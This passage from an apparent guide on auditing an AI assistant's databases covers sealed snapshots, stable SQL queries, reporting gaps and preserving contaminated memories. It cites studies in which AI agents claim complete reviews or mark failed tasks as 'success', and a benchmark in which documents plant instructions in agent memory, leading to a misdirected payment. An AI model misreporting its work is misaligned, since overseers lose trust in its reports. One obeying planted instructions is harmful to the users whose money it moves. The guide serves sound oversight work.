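These queries use three tables in the assistant's database. In `memories`, the `source_id` column identifies the user message or tool result each memory came from, and the assistant left it empty for memories that were guesses. The `sessions` table has a `status` for each session. In `tool_calls`, `is_error` is 1 for a failed call and 0 for a successful one. All three entries give the hash of `query/assistant.db`, which starts with `d3927b6e`, and the software version, SQLite 3.51.3.

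**How many memories did the assistant have?**

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM memories;
```

The expected result is 1,000. The entry also gives the auditors' count from the live database, so a reader would notice if the copy were missing the 35 memories from the log.

**How many memories have no outside source?**

```sql
SELECT count(*) AS memories,
       count(*) - count(source_id) AS no_source
FROM memories;
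```

The expected result is 1,000 memories, 140 of them without a source. `count(source_id)` skips rows where `source_id` is NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. It does count empty text, so the auditors need to check how the assistant's software records a missing source.

Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a mistaken assumption about missing sources. According to a code comment, demonstration rows had no source value. This was true of a different database, but in the table under examination, the source column could not contain NULL, and none of the 124,432 rows had an empty source. A query based on the comment would have returned zero, which could easily be mistaken for a real result.

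**What tool records are there for the 52 reported completions?**

```sql
SELECT s.id,
       count(t.id) AS calls,
       count(CASE WHEN t.is_error = 1 THEN 1 END) AS failed,
       count(t.id) - count(t.is_error) AS no_outcome
FROM sessions AS s
LEFT JOIN tool_calls AS t ON t.session_id = s.id
WHERE s.status = 'completed'
GROUP BY s.id
ORDER BY s.id;
```

The query should return 52 rows from a population of 60 sessions, and the entry includes a hash of those rows. Each row gives the session's total number of tool calls, the number that failed and the number with no recorded outcome. The assistant may have retried a failed call and completed the task, so the auditors still have to read the records before judging each completion.

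The query uses a `LEFT JOIN` because an ordinary `JOIN` would drop completed sessions that made no tool calls, the sessions an auditor would most want to see. According to SQLite's documentation, a `LEFT JOIN` keeps such a session and fills the missing tool-call columns with NULL. The query counts `t.id` because `count(*)` would count the NULL-filled row as a tool call.

The auditors can also run the query without the `WHERE` line and add up the calls for all 60 sessions. If the total is less than 4,200, some tool calls don't belong to any session in the table.

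### Searching fields instead of text

All three queries use columns with defined meanings. If the assistant had written its history as free text, the auditors would have had to search for words such as "failed", which also appear in calls that succeeded.

*Agent Flight Recorder* compares the two approaches in tests. The paper's software records each action in separate fields, including what the agent proposed, which safety rules it was checked against, who approved it and which other agent requested it. The researchers planted failures in simulated histories and measured precision, the share of returned records that were relevant.

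| What the query looked for | Text search of a plain log | Query on structured fields |
|---|---|---|
| The safety check on a destructive action | 79 matches, 1 relevant (precision 0.013) | precision 1.0 |
| Whether another agent had delegated that action | 13 matches, 1 relevant (precision 0.077) | precision 1.0 |
| The setting that pointed the agent at the wrong system | 2 matches, 1 relevant (precision 0.5) | precision 1.0 |

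The delegation query did well because it could follow the link from each record to the event that led to it. A search for the word "delegation" returned every delegation in the log.

These differences are probably larger than an auditor would see in practice. The scenarios were synthetic, the researchers wrote the queries, and each test ran once. They compared their system with a plain log, not an established audit system. The structured query for the safety check named the exact rule, while the text search looked for the general terms "policy_eval" and "guardrail", so a more careful text search might have done better. The advantage of following a link is more likely to hold in real incidents, because a word search can't follow links.

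### What makes a query unstable

Even an exact query on an unchanged file can give different results on different occasions.

| Cause | What can change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No `ORDER BY` | The order of the rows | Sort by a unique key |
| Ties at a `LIMIT` | Which rows appear | Add a unique key as the last sort column |
| The current time | Which records count as recent | Write the snapshot's time into the query |
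| Text-sorting rules | The order, and which words count as the same | Name the rule in the query |
| Floating-point sums | The last digits, and any result close to a threshold | Add whole numbers, such as cents instead of dollars |
| A column that is neither grouped nor summarised | The value shown for each group | Group by the column, or state which value to take |

SQL doesn't define the order of rows unless the query has an `ORDER BY` clause. Rauber and colleagues give an example from MySQL, which can store tables in several ways. One keeps rows in index order and another in the order they arrived. An administrator can switch between them without telling anyone, and the same query may then return its rows in a different order. SQLite has a setting for testing, `reverse_unordered_selects`, that reverses the results of many queries without an `ORDER BY`. If a published figure changes when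 the auditors turn it on, the query needs fixing.

**Ties at a `LIMIT`.** If the auditors list the assistant's ten most-used tools and two are tied for tenth place, the database can return either one. Sorting by number of calls and then by tool name makes it return the same one every time. If leaving out a tied tool would be misleading, the auditors can list all the tied tools.

A query for memories from "the last 30 days" that uses the computer's clock will find fewer of them each day and eventually none, because a sealed snapshot receives no new memories.

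**Text-sorting rules** can change counts as well as order. Under SQLite's `NOCASE` rule, a query that groups calls by tool would combine "Calendar" and "calendar". Adding `COLLATE BINARY` keeps them separate. Order can also vary between databases because SQLite puts missing values (NULL) first in ascending order, while PostgreSQL puts them last by default.

**Floating-point sums.** Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. The difference usually doesn't matter, but Jeon found an automatic detector that passed its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points, because of a rounding effect. An entry that compares a value with a threshold should therefore include both numbers as well as the yes-or-no result.

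**Ungrouped columns.** If a query counts memories by kind and also selects their text, SQLite usually takes the text from an arbitrary memory in each group. Most other databases reject the query.

### Replaying 147 queries

A replay of a real audit shows how often some of these problems occur. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent look for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web pages for training language models. The agent could query the 26.5 million documents but not change them, and the software logged every call. The researchers later reran all 147 read-only calls that should have been repeatable and compared the results with the log.

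| Result of the replay | Calls |
|---|---|
| Identical byte for byte | 139 |
| Same rows in a different order | 5 |
| Different rows | 3 |

All three calls that returned different rows used a `LIMIT` and had ties at the cutoff. Two came from a tool that listed the most common websites, and several sites had the same number of documents. The agent wrote the third query itself, and six web addresses were tied. The researchers corrected the website tool so it always breaks ties the same way, but they can't prevent the agent from writing another query with the same fault.

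If the researchers had stored only a hash of each result, eight calls would have failed the check, although five of them returned the right rows. Sorting the rows before hashing would have prevented those five false alarms, but not the other three failures, because those calls returned different rows.

This was a good result for queries that an agent wrote while exploring. Auditors can expect to do better with a short set of published queries, since they can check every `LIMIT` and `ORDER BY` by hand. If an agent helps with an audit, auditors should check its final queries the same way before publishing them.

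Jeon found a similar fault in a report that listed four tied rows in a particular order, as if the order meant something. Jeon noticed it only when turning the report's figures into a script that others could run, which required specifying how to sort the rows. No conclusion depended on the order, but readers who reran the query and got a different order could have wasted time looking for the cause.

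### Why a query needs a denominator

An audit query can return zero because nothing was wrong or because it had nothing to examine. Jeon describes a release gate, an automatic check that can block new software from going out, that confused the two for about two weeks. It guarded a system for detecting certain conditions in sensor data. One recorded run took 48 seconds and passed, although much of the checking had never happened:

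- The part that looked for false alarms had run none of its two checks.
- The part that looked for inconsistent results had run six of its eight.

The checks had failed to run because nobody had set up one of the databases they needed. The software correctly marked them as unavailable. The gate then counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, so with no results it found no violations and passed. A second rule failed only if the answer was "false", so it passed when the answer was missing.

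Jeon's repair made the gate print how many checks had run and how many should have run. It also added a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next run failed because only six of the eight checks ran, although the gate had been passing with the same six for two weeks. It passed again only after the team fixed the missing parts and all eight checks ran.

The system is anonymous and outsiders can't inspect it, so readers have to take Jeon's word for the history. But the fault is easy to reproduce. According to SQLite's documentation, a query that counts rows without grouping them always returns one row, even if the table is empty. An auditor who counts failed tool calls in an empty table therefore gets 0, the same result as if every call had succeeded.

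The auditors of the invented assistant can avoid this by building the third answer into the query. This one asks whether every tool call succeeded:

```sql
SELECT count(*) AS calls,
       count(is_error) AS calls_with_outcome,
       CASE
         WHEN sum(is_error) > 0 THEN 'no'
         WHEN count(*) <> 4200
           OR count(is_error) < count(*) THEN 'unable to determine'
         ELSE 'yes'
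       END AS all_succeeded
FROM tool_calls;
```

The query checks for failed calls before it checks for missing records, because one failed call is enough to answer "no" even if the records are incomplete. A "yes" requires all 4,200 calls, each with a recorded outcome. The query returns "unable to determine" on an empty table.

The expected number has to come from a source other than the query's own results. In the invented audit, it is the count the auditors took through the live database. Jeon made this mistake in a different tool, which checked files for confidential names before they went into version control. The tool left out deleted files before counting, so it reported that it had checked three files out of three when there were four. Jeon recommends testing every such check with an input in which nothing runs, because ordinary test data won't reveal the problem.

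Šuppa and colleagues used a third answer when they ran their Slovak tests on the original FineWeb2 data, which lacks some of the columns in their version. Their software filled the missing columns with NULL, so five of the seven tests for bad documents would have found nothing and passed. It reported those five as "unmeasurable" instead.

Even with a complete denominator, a query may measure the wrong thing. Jeon's repaired gate could confirm that every check had run, but it would still allow a release if a detector ran and missed what it was supposed to find.

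### Fixing queries in advance or exploring first

Auditors who write their queries after looking at the data can choose, even unintentionally, the ones that give the most striking figures. For example, if there are ten reasonable ways to define a completed session, and the auditors try them all but publish only the figure that makes the assistant look worst, that figure can mislead readers even if it is accurate.

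Fixing the queries in advance prevents this. The auditors can write them from the table definitions, or try them on a test installation, without seeing the assistant's records. They hash the query file and get an outside timestamp for it before opening the snapshot. Readers can compare that time with the chain of custody, which shows when the auditors first had access to the data.

Auditors who only run queries they wrote in advance will miss problems they didn't expect. Šuppa and colleagues deliberately gave their agent no list of defects to look for. In three runs it produced seven findings, including a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3 percent of the documents. For each finding, the agent wrote a query to select the affected documents.

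The researchers then tested the findings on documents that the agent had not read. A native speaker judged a sample for each finding without knowing which finding the documents came from. For six of the seven findings, between 53 and 100 percent of the documents were defective, compared with 8 percent of a random sample. The query for the seventh was meant to find machine-translated pages, but only 7 percent of its documents were defective. The samples were small, with 12 to 21 documents per finding, and only one person judged them. They were still large enough to show that the seventh finding had no support, and the researchers published it as a "candidate" instead of an accepted finding.

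They also ran all seven queries unchanged on 28,720 documents kept separate from the ones the agent explored. Each query selected about the same share of documents as before, including the unsupported one, which selected 0.29 percent of the separate documents and 0.28 percent of the original ones. A query can therefore give a stable result on new data even if its description of the records is wrong, so somebody has to read a sample.

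Labels show readers how much freedom the auditors had when they wrote each query. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) provide a good model in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*. They recorded their main tests before collecting or analysing the data and identified the checks they added afterwards. They designed a follow-up after seeing the main result and presented it as descriptive rather than as confirmation. They also documented that they changed the program that read the models' answers because the first nine answers came back in an unexpected format.

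Auditors could use three labels based on this practice:

- **Fixed in advance:** the auditors sealed the query before opening the snapshot, and they publish its result whatever it is.
- **Amended:** they sealed the query but had to change it, and they publish both versions with the reason.
- **Exploratory:** they wrote the query after seeing the data, and they say roughly how many alternatives they tried.

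In the invented audit, the auditors would fix the queries for total memories, memories without a source and tool records in advance. If they then noticed that many of the newest memories were guesses, a query comparing old and new memories would be exploratory. Its count would be correct for this snapshot, since it covers all 1,000 memories. To find out whether the assistant had really started guessing more often, the auditors could seal the same query and run it on next month's snapshot, counting only the memories added since the first snapshot.

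## Turning query results into findings

The completed-sessions query returns 52 rows, but each row shows only that the assistant marked the session as completed. The auditors have to compare each mark with that session's tool records before they can make a claim about the work.

### Three ways to report the 52 completions

The auditors read the tool records for all 52 sessions and reach one of three verdicts on each:

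- **Supported (45 sessions).** The records include every action the task needed, each with a successful result.
- **Contradicted (3 sessions).** A necessary action failed and no later attempt succeeded. In session 17, for example, the user asked the assistant to move a meeting, the calendar tool returned an error, and the assistant didn't try again.
- **Missing (4 sessions).** The task needed a tool, but the database contains no tool calls for the session.

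They could report this in several ways.

| Statement | Completion rate | Does the evidence allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant completed 52 sessions." | 52 of 52 (100%) | No, the tool records contradict three of the marks |
| "The assistant completed 45 of the 48 sessions we could check." | 45 of 48 (94%) | Only if the report also mentions the other four |
| "Tool records support 45 of the 52 completions, contradict 3 and are missing for 4." | Between 45 and 49 of 52 (87% to 94%) | Yes |

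The range in the last row covers every possibility for the four missing sessions, from none completed to all completed. Creadore and Woakz did the same calculation for tool calls in Praxa, an AI agent system. Of the completed calls with a recorded duration, 98.6 percent took 30 seconds or less, but 437 of the 7,505 calls had no duration. Counting all 437 as over 30 seconds, and then all as 30 seconds or less, gave a range of 92.8 to 98.7 percent. In both examples, leaving out the missing cases gives a figure close to the top of the range, which is the best result the system could have had.

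Reporting seven false completions would be a mistake in the other direction. A missing tool call shows that an action didn't happen only if the log is complete. The auditors can't establish that for these four sessions, so they record them as "unable to determine".

### How often agents report work they haven't done

Such checks have found many false reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with their tool records. They counted a file as opened if a tool result contained at least one line unique to that file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152.

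The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The method does carry over to an audit. Smyth and colleagues asked only whether the reported work took place, so they didn't have to decide whether an agent meant to mislead anyone. They also collected subagents' records. Without those, they would have counted a file as unopened even if a subagent had read it.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied records very similar to the assistant's completion marks. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish a task. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so Advani excluded them. The other two wrote "success" on 1,425 of the 1,879 failed tasks for which they gave a status. The models were old, such as GPT-4o, but auditors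 should still check whether an agent's software ever records anything except success, because if it doesn't, the marks can't distinguish completed tasks from failed ones.

Advani also asked AI models to judge whether agents had completed customer-service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of the five models scored above 0.65 with any prompt. They tended to judge a task complete when the agent's closing message was confident, but removing those messages didn't bring any score above 0.65. Newer models may do better, but with only 52 sessions, the auditors can read the records themselves.

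### Right answers without evidence

A reader can also reach the correct answer by guessing. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. Each of the 64 cases had one action and one value from it, such as the account number in a transfer. The researchers had asked the agents to explain each action before taking it and to cite the inputs they relied on, using labels such as `in-3`.

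Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the evidence and answered three questions about each case:

1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The readers answered using four different sets of evidence. A program computed the reference answers from the full records. A reader's answer to the first or third question counted as correct only if the supplied evidence justified it. If the evidence was insufficient, the correct response was to say so. The table shows correct answers out of 64, with unsupported answers to the third question in the last column.

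| Evidence supplied | Reader | User's request | Earlier records | Agent's citation | Unsupported citation answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool log | Luna | 63 | 60 | 64 | 0 |
| Tool log | Sonnet | 64 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Tool log and agent's account | Luna | 55 | 55 | 32 | 27 |
| Tool log and agent's account | Sonnet | 64 | 63 | 24 | 28 |
| Tool log and original inputs | Luna | 63 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
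| Tool log and original inputs | Sonnet | 64 | 64 | 58 | 6 |
| All of these | Luna | 62 | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| All of these | Sonnet | 59 | 64 | 50 | 7 |

The agent's account didn't help either reader find the records that contained the value, and it led both to make unsupported claims about citations. With the tool log alone, they had no citations to read and correctly declined to answer all 64 times. When they also had the account, they could see labels such as `in-3` but not the table that linked each label to a record, and they often guessed. Of their 55 unsupported answers, 41 matched the full records, so a grader who checked only for a match would have marked them correct.

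In a second experiment, Yun and colleagues supplied the tool log and the agent's account again, with and without the missing table. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the citation question without the table.

| Answers in those 28 cases | Luna, no table | Luna, with table | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 0 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| Correctly declined to answer | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
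| Unsupported | 21 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Unsupported, but matched the full records | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

In one case, an agent read a bill, paid the account number on it and cited `in-3`. Sonnet correctly identified `in-3` as the bill both with and without the table, but without the table its answer was a guess that nobody could check from the evidence supplied.

Adding a second reader doesn't solve this, because without the table both readers gave the same unsupported answer in 11 cases. Replacing the labels with random ones reduced Luna's unsupported answers from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. Even with the table, each reader got 15 of the 64 citation questions wrong. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes, so auditors should use a query for links of this kind.

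The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and each reader answered only once under each condition. Yun and colleagues removed the table on purpose, so their results don't measure how often real logs lack one, but they show why each finding must name its records and the evidence must include the links between them. For session 17, the auditors name the session and the failed calendar call, which the `session_id` column links. If a memory's `source_id` pointed to a message missing from the snapshot, they would report its source as unresolved, even if they could guess which one it was.

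### Why auditors should publish the gaps

*FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) audited ten AI models that traded cryptocurrency and shares with simulated money at real market prices. In each round, a model could place orders and then had to report what had happened. The team recalculated its results from the stored files instead of reusing the scores on its dashboard.

For the cryptocurrency trading, all 7,299 round files and 14,834 files of calls to the models matched their recorded hashes and sizes. The hashes came from the team's own index, so the match is weaker evidence than an outside seal would be. The paper also lists what was missing or irregular:

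- The team could not find 840 secondary journals of attempted rounds. It had the main records for the associated rounds.
- One report had a start record but no result, so the team kept the file and left it out of the count of completed calls.
- One round had a number that didn't fit its date. The team kept the record and sorted it by time.
- A stricter rule removed 55 checks from the denominator. These checks tested whether models had kept promises about their accounts, such as holding a minimum share in cash. The team dropped a check if it didn't have a recent, reliable price for every asset in the account.

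The dropped checks show why such details belong in the report. Fifty-three of them concerned share trading, where the models kept 196 of the 202 promises that the team could still check, or 97 percent. The rate would be 77 percent if the models broke all 53 unchecked promises, and 98 percent if they kept them all. Readers can calculate this range only because the paper gives the number of dropped checks.

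Readers can also see which claims a gap affects. The missing journals don't change the accuracy of the models' reports in the 7,299 rounds, but without them the team can't say how often attempted rounds succeeded. If the team hadn't disclosed the gap and an outsider had found it later, readers would reasonably wonder what else was missing.

*Report Content*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, tells auditors to describe important weaknesses in the evidence next to the findings they affect, as well as in the methods section. Auditors should also report when someone denied or excessively delayed their access to records.

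A complete denominator can still mislead if it mixes very different cases. In cryptocurrency trading, the models kept 94 percent of the promises the team could check. They kept 98 percent when they placed no orders, but only 63 percent (176 of 281) when they tried to trade. Cases without orders were much more common, so they dominated the overall figure.

### When a metric's name is misleading

Creadore and Woakz found three figures in the Praxa records that were correct as arithmetic but easy to misread.

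| What a reader might conclude | What the figure measured |
|---|---|
| A test of how the agent selects tools had no failures | No failures outside a list of known problems; 27 of the 139 cases failed |
| The slowest 1 percent of tool calls ran for almost 25 days | The age of calls that the user's app had abandoned; 99 percent of the timed calls that the server recorded as completed took about 38 seconds or less |
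| A new way of shortening the conversation history cut the text sent to the model by 94 percent | The saving on the second of two requests; for both together it was 47 percent |

Readers could misunderstand "completed" in the same way, so the auditors' report should define the word where it gives the figure of 52.

To find such a definition, auditors have to know which code wrote the records. Creadore and Woakz gave the Git commit, or exact saved version, of the code they read. But the test report came from a different version, and they couldn't show that the database matched either one. They also extracted the data in separate queries over about nine minutes, so it wasn't a single consistent copy.

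The database holds 121 calls with a duration of exactly 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, or about 25 days, which is the largest number that fits in the column. The database code the auditors read calculates the age of an abandoned call and caps it at this maximum, and all 121 calls are labeled as abandoned. This explanation is convincing, but the auditors can't prove that the same code was running when the database stored those values, so the count is more certain than the explanation.

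The auditors of the invented assistant recorded its software version at the time of the snapshot, but an earlier version may have written some of the 60 sessions. They should check the dates of any updates before applying one definition of "completed" to every session.

### A template for a finding

Yin and colleagues propose a standard set of details for linking a claim to its evidence. These include identifiers for the claim and the record, the exact place in the record, the value found there and its role, such as supporting or contradicting the claim. Under their proposal, every final claim needs such a link, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label. If the auditors hide a record for privacy, they should still show that it exists so readers can tell private evidence from missing evidence.

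The auditors could report the three contradicted completions like this. The record numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Tool records contradict 3 of the 52 sessions that the assistant marked as completed. |
| Query | The completed-sessions query, fixed in advance and run on `query/assistant.db` (hash `d3927b6e`) with SQLite 3.51.3. Two auditors then read the records for each session. |
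| Records | Session 17, call 1204: the calendar update failed. Session 33, call 2377: an email failed to send. Session 58, call 4051: a file upload failed. No later call in these sessions completed the action. |
| Population | All 52 sessions marked as completed, out of 60 sessions in the snapshot. |
| Gaps | Four of the 52 sessions have no tool calls, so the number of false completions could be as high as 7. The auditors did not examine the 8 sessions without a completion mark. |
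| Confidence | High that the records show three failed actions. Moderate that the tasks remained unfinished, because a tool can report an error after the action has gone through. |

The claim should be no broader than the population. These records cover one assistant up to the date of the snapshot, so they can't show how often it will report false completions next year. GAO tells auditors to relate the number of problems to the number of cases examined and to limit their conclusions if the results don't apply more widely.

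The confidence entry should separate what the records contain from what the auditors infer. Creadore and Woakz do this with labels such as "verified", "supported", "preliminary" and "not established". They use "not established" for claims that their audit could not confirm but that may still be true.

Before publication, someone who didn't work on the audit should check each finding against the records it cites, which GAO calls referencing. GAO standards also require the report to summarise the responsible officials' views. The assistant's operator may be able to explain why the four sessions have no tool calls, or supply logs from another system. The auditors should hash any new logs separately and record when they received them, because the operator could have created them after seeing the draft.

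## Keeping contaminated data as evidence

The auditors keep the hypothetical assistant's 140 guesses in the sealed copy because the guesses are the best evidence of what went wrong. Their dates show when the assistant started guessing, and their text shows what it guessed about. The auditors should do any cleaning on a duplicate.

### Kinds of contamination

Auditors may come across five kinds of contamination, and they need different evidence to recognise each one.

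| Kind | Invented example | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data labelled as measurements | A test program writes temperatures under a thermometer's name | The code that writes to the table |
| Leaked test answers | The assistant saves the answers to a test and later takes the same test again | Memories that contain the answers and are older than the second test |
| The agent's own errors stored as facts | The assistant guesses a user's time zone from one late message | Memories with no outside source |
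| Planted records | A document tells the assistant to send all payments to a new account | The document or message that the memory came from |
| Writes made by the audit | An auditor asks the assistant what it remembers, which adds a 61st session | The times in the chain of custody |

A contaminated record can still be accurate. Leaked test answers may all be correct, but the second test score no longer measures what the assistant can work out for itself. The 61st session took place, but it would inflate a count of the assistant's ordinary work. Auditors can avoid that problem by taking the snapshot before they ask the agent anything.

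A record can also belong to two kinds. If the assistant summarises a planted instruction in its own words, the summary looks like the assistant's mistake until someone finds the document that contained the instruction.

### A sensor database with no measurements

The database behind Jeon's faulty release gate is an extreme case of simulated data. One table had 124,432 rows of what looked like sensor readings. Five of the labels in its source column named measuring instruments, such as `temp_probe_1` and `press_gauge_1`, but programs had generated every value. One was a physics simulator that ran alongside the system and wrote to the same tables.

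A confidence column made the data look more trustworthy. Four of the five instrument labels always had "high" confidence, and the fifth, `virtual_probe_1`, always had "medium". The column added no information because the label alone determined the confidence.

Checking a sample of rows could have missed a few real readings, so Jeon accounted for the whole table. It divided into four segments, and Jeon compared the size of each with an independent prediction:

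```
3,066 + 120,960 + 270 + 136 = 124,432
```

No rows were left over. The segment of 270 rows was a curve that the software generated when a person approved a repair, and it was stored under an instrument's name. In the companion paper *Empty Intersection*, Jeon (2026) recalculated the curve from constants in the code and reproduced all 270 rows exactly. That is stronger evidence than a matching count, because a segment of the right size could still contain unexpected rows.

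Jeon could not have studied this contamination on a fresh installation, because the database had built up rows that no set-up program produces, including the curves that appeared only after a person's approval. Reinstalling the software would have replaced that database with a clean one, leaving Jeon no way to find out what had happened.

Jeon therefore froze a copy made of table exports and table definitions from the running system. The copy loads into two empty containers (isolated environments for running software), and a script then checks 33 properties of the result. The finished copy passes all 33 checks.

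The first export files opened normally and matched their hashes, but the database couldn't load them because the export had garbled quotation marks and line breaks. One export also lacked two data types that two of the tables needed. Both faults appeared within seconds of the first attempt to restore the files. The 33 general checks helped again later, when a loading script left out part of the copy. Three of them failed, although all 27 checks written for that experiment passed.

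The copy captures one development machine at one moment, so it can't show how common such contamination is. Readers can check the figures against the frozen copy, but the original is anonymous, so they can't confirm that the copy matches it.

### How false memories build up without an attacker

An agent that reads its own memories can copy an error many times. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* measured this with a store that started with ten records about an invented company, some of which gave a figure with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, a language model received eight records chosen at random and answered an ordinary question about the company. The software added each answer to the store and never deleted anything.

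When nine of the ten starting records were false, the one true record always remained, so false records could make up at most 159 of the final 160, or 99.4 percent. The researchers ran this version 220 times with five models:

- In 173 runs, most of the store was false at the end. One model reached the 99.4 percent ceiling in 28 of its 44 runs.
- In 39 runs, less than a third of the store was false at the end.
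- Only 8 runs ended in between.

Two runs of the same model show how small the initial difference can be. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run, it gave the true figure in 148 of its 150 answers, including the first, and 7 percent of the store was false at the end. In the other, it repeated the false figure at the first step and never gave the true one, and 99.4 percent of the store was false at the end.

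The researchers supplied the first false records themselves, so the experiment shows how errors spread but not how often they start. The results also depend on how the software chooses records. Many real agents rank memories by similarity to the question instead of picking them at random. In a smaller test where one in ten records was false at the start, ranking reduced the share of runs that ended with mostly false records from 53 percent to 3 percent. When nine in ten were false at the start, every run with ranking ended with mostly false records.

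In *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*, the developer ישראל חן describes the same thing on a small scale. In April 2026, the developer asked a personal agent about Claude Mythos, and it wrongly answered that Anthropic's model was "folklore". The agent normally used a model on the developer's own computer, but that model was timing out, so the software had passed the question to Anthropic's Sonnet.

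Another part of the software then summarised the conversation and saved the summary as memories. Rows 498 to 502 of the SQLite database all had "summary" as their source, and four of the five were labelled "fact". Three of those four were false. The fourth, which said that the user had been asking about what they believed was a cybersecurity model, fairly described the conversation. Four days later, in a new session, the agent repeated the false claim.

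The developer had first suspected an intruder and taken the agent offline. The rows showed where the claims came from and how the software had labelled them, which pointed to the summarising step instead. This is one person's report, and nobody else has published a check of the database, although the developer offers its hash on request.

### Why cleaning in place destroys evidence

If the developer had deleted the five rows as soon as the error was found, the agent might have stopped repeating it. But the developer would have had much less reason to suspect the summarising step, which could have gone on recording other mistakes as facts.

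Deleting a false record also makes it harder to trace how far the error spread. Suppose an assistant guessed that a user was in UTC+1, scheduled six meetings on that basis, and then saved a memory that the user prefers early calls. If somebody deletes the original guess, the meetings and the second memory remain, but the record connecting them is gone, so the second memory looks like an independent observation.

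Automatic cleaning can remove the wrong records. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* tested a rule that admitted a new answer only if it agreed with the majority. Once most of the store was false, the rule kept out corrections, and every model's store ended about 99 percent false. Cleaning such a store by keeping the most common answer would delete the only true records left.

Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is also unreliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in 310 test cases and ran each case on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In one example, a document lists 30 June as the end date of a temporary payment procedure. The agent saves the procedure without the end date and in July sends a payment to an account that is no longer in use.

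The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2 percent of all cases. Chen and colleagues then had the agents repair a copy of each poisoned memory. They counted a repair as successful only if the harmful content was gone or neutralised and every memory that should have survived was still there. To check this, they compared the stored memories before and after the repair instead of relying on the agent's report. Only 56.1 percent of the repairs succeeded. An auditor who deletes particular rows by number can be more precise than an agent, but must first work out which rows to delete.

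That judgement can be wrong too. A reader of the developer's post found no evidence that Claude Mythos existed and asked whether Sonnet might have been right, which would have made the supposedly false memories true. The developer replied with links to Anthropic's announcements. If the developer had been mistaken and the rows had been deleted, nobody could have restored them.

The operator can preserve false memories as evidence without letting the agent go on using them. They can pause the agent, let the auditors take and seal a copy, and then repair the live store. If the agent is about to do serious harm, the operator should stop it first and record what they changed and when.

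### Labelling the records and deriving a cleaned copy

The auditors can separate good records from bad ones without touching the evidence:

1. Seal the contaminated copy, as for any other snapshot, before anyone starts labelling.
2. Write a label for every record in a separate file, and hash that file.
3. Use a published script to produce a cleaned copy from the sealed copy and the labels.
4. Run the same queries on both copies and report both sets of results.

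Jeon followed the second step by calculating labels from the stored fields and never adding them to the frozen database. If Jeon had added a column, later readers would have been checking a modified copy. The formula also needed two constants that weren't in the data, so a reader with only the database could not have reproduced all the labels. The published script has to include any such values.

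In the invented audit, part of the label file could look like this. The details are invented.

| Memory | Label | Reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | sourced | Its source is a message from the user | script |
| 412 | guess | It has no source, and no earlier message states a time zone | script, confirmed by an auditor |
| 413 | sourced | Its source is a result from the calendar tool | script |

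Records of unknown origin also need a label. Jeon found that 3,070 of 194,620 rows came from data files whose producing code was missing, so no labelling scheme could show how they were made. Jeon also points to an international standard for statistical data under which a user may treat a value with no status as "normal". If an auditor leaves the label blank, readers may wrongly treat the record as normal too, so writing "unknown" is safer.

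If the auditors change their minds about a record, they publish a new version of the label file and keep the old one. The sealed database stays the same, and readers can see which labels changed and whether the change affected any result.

The auditors don't have to delete anything to produce the cleaned version. In SQLite, they can put the labels in a second database and create a temporary view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table:

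```sql
ATTACH 'labels.db' AS audit;

CREATE TEMP VIEW cleaned AS
SELECT m.*
FROM main.memories AS m
JOIN audit.labels AS l ON l.memory_id = m.id
WHERE l.label = 'sourced';

SELECT count(*) FROM cleaned;
```

The expected result is 860. The view disappears when the auditor closes the connection, and the original file doesn't change. Any memory without a label would silently drop out of the view, so the auditors should first check that the label file has exactly one entry for each of the 1,000 memories. To give readers a cleaned file, they can have the script write the view's rows to a new database and add its hash to the published results.

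The script removes the guesses, but some of the 860 remaining memories may still be wrong. The effects of the guesses also remain, since the six meetings are still in the tool records. The cleaned copy therefore can't show what the assistant would have done if it had never guessed.

### Which records the agent used

The share of bad records in a store may differ from the share among the records the agent reads. Suppose the assistant's database includes a log of its last 200 memory retrievals, 50 of which returned a guess.

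| | Total | Guesses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories in the store | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Last 200 retrievals | 200 | 50 | 25% |

Reporting only the first row would understate the problem, because the assistant retrieved each guess, on average, about twice as often as each of its other memories. This may be because the software favours recent memories, which include more guesses than older ones. The auditors could test this by comparing the dates of the retrieved memories with those of the whole store.

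They can get the second row by joining the retrieval log to the label file:

```sql
SELECT count(*) AS retrievals,
       count(CASE WHEN l.label = 'guess' THEN 1 END) AS guesses,
       count(DISTINCT CASE WHEN l.label = 'guess'
                           THEN r.memory_id END) AS different_guesses
FROM main.retrievals AS r
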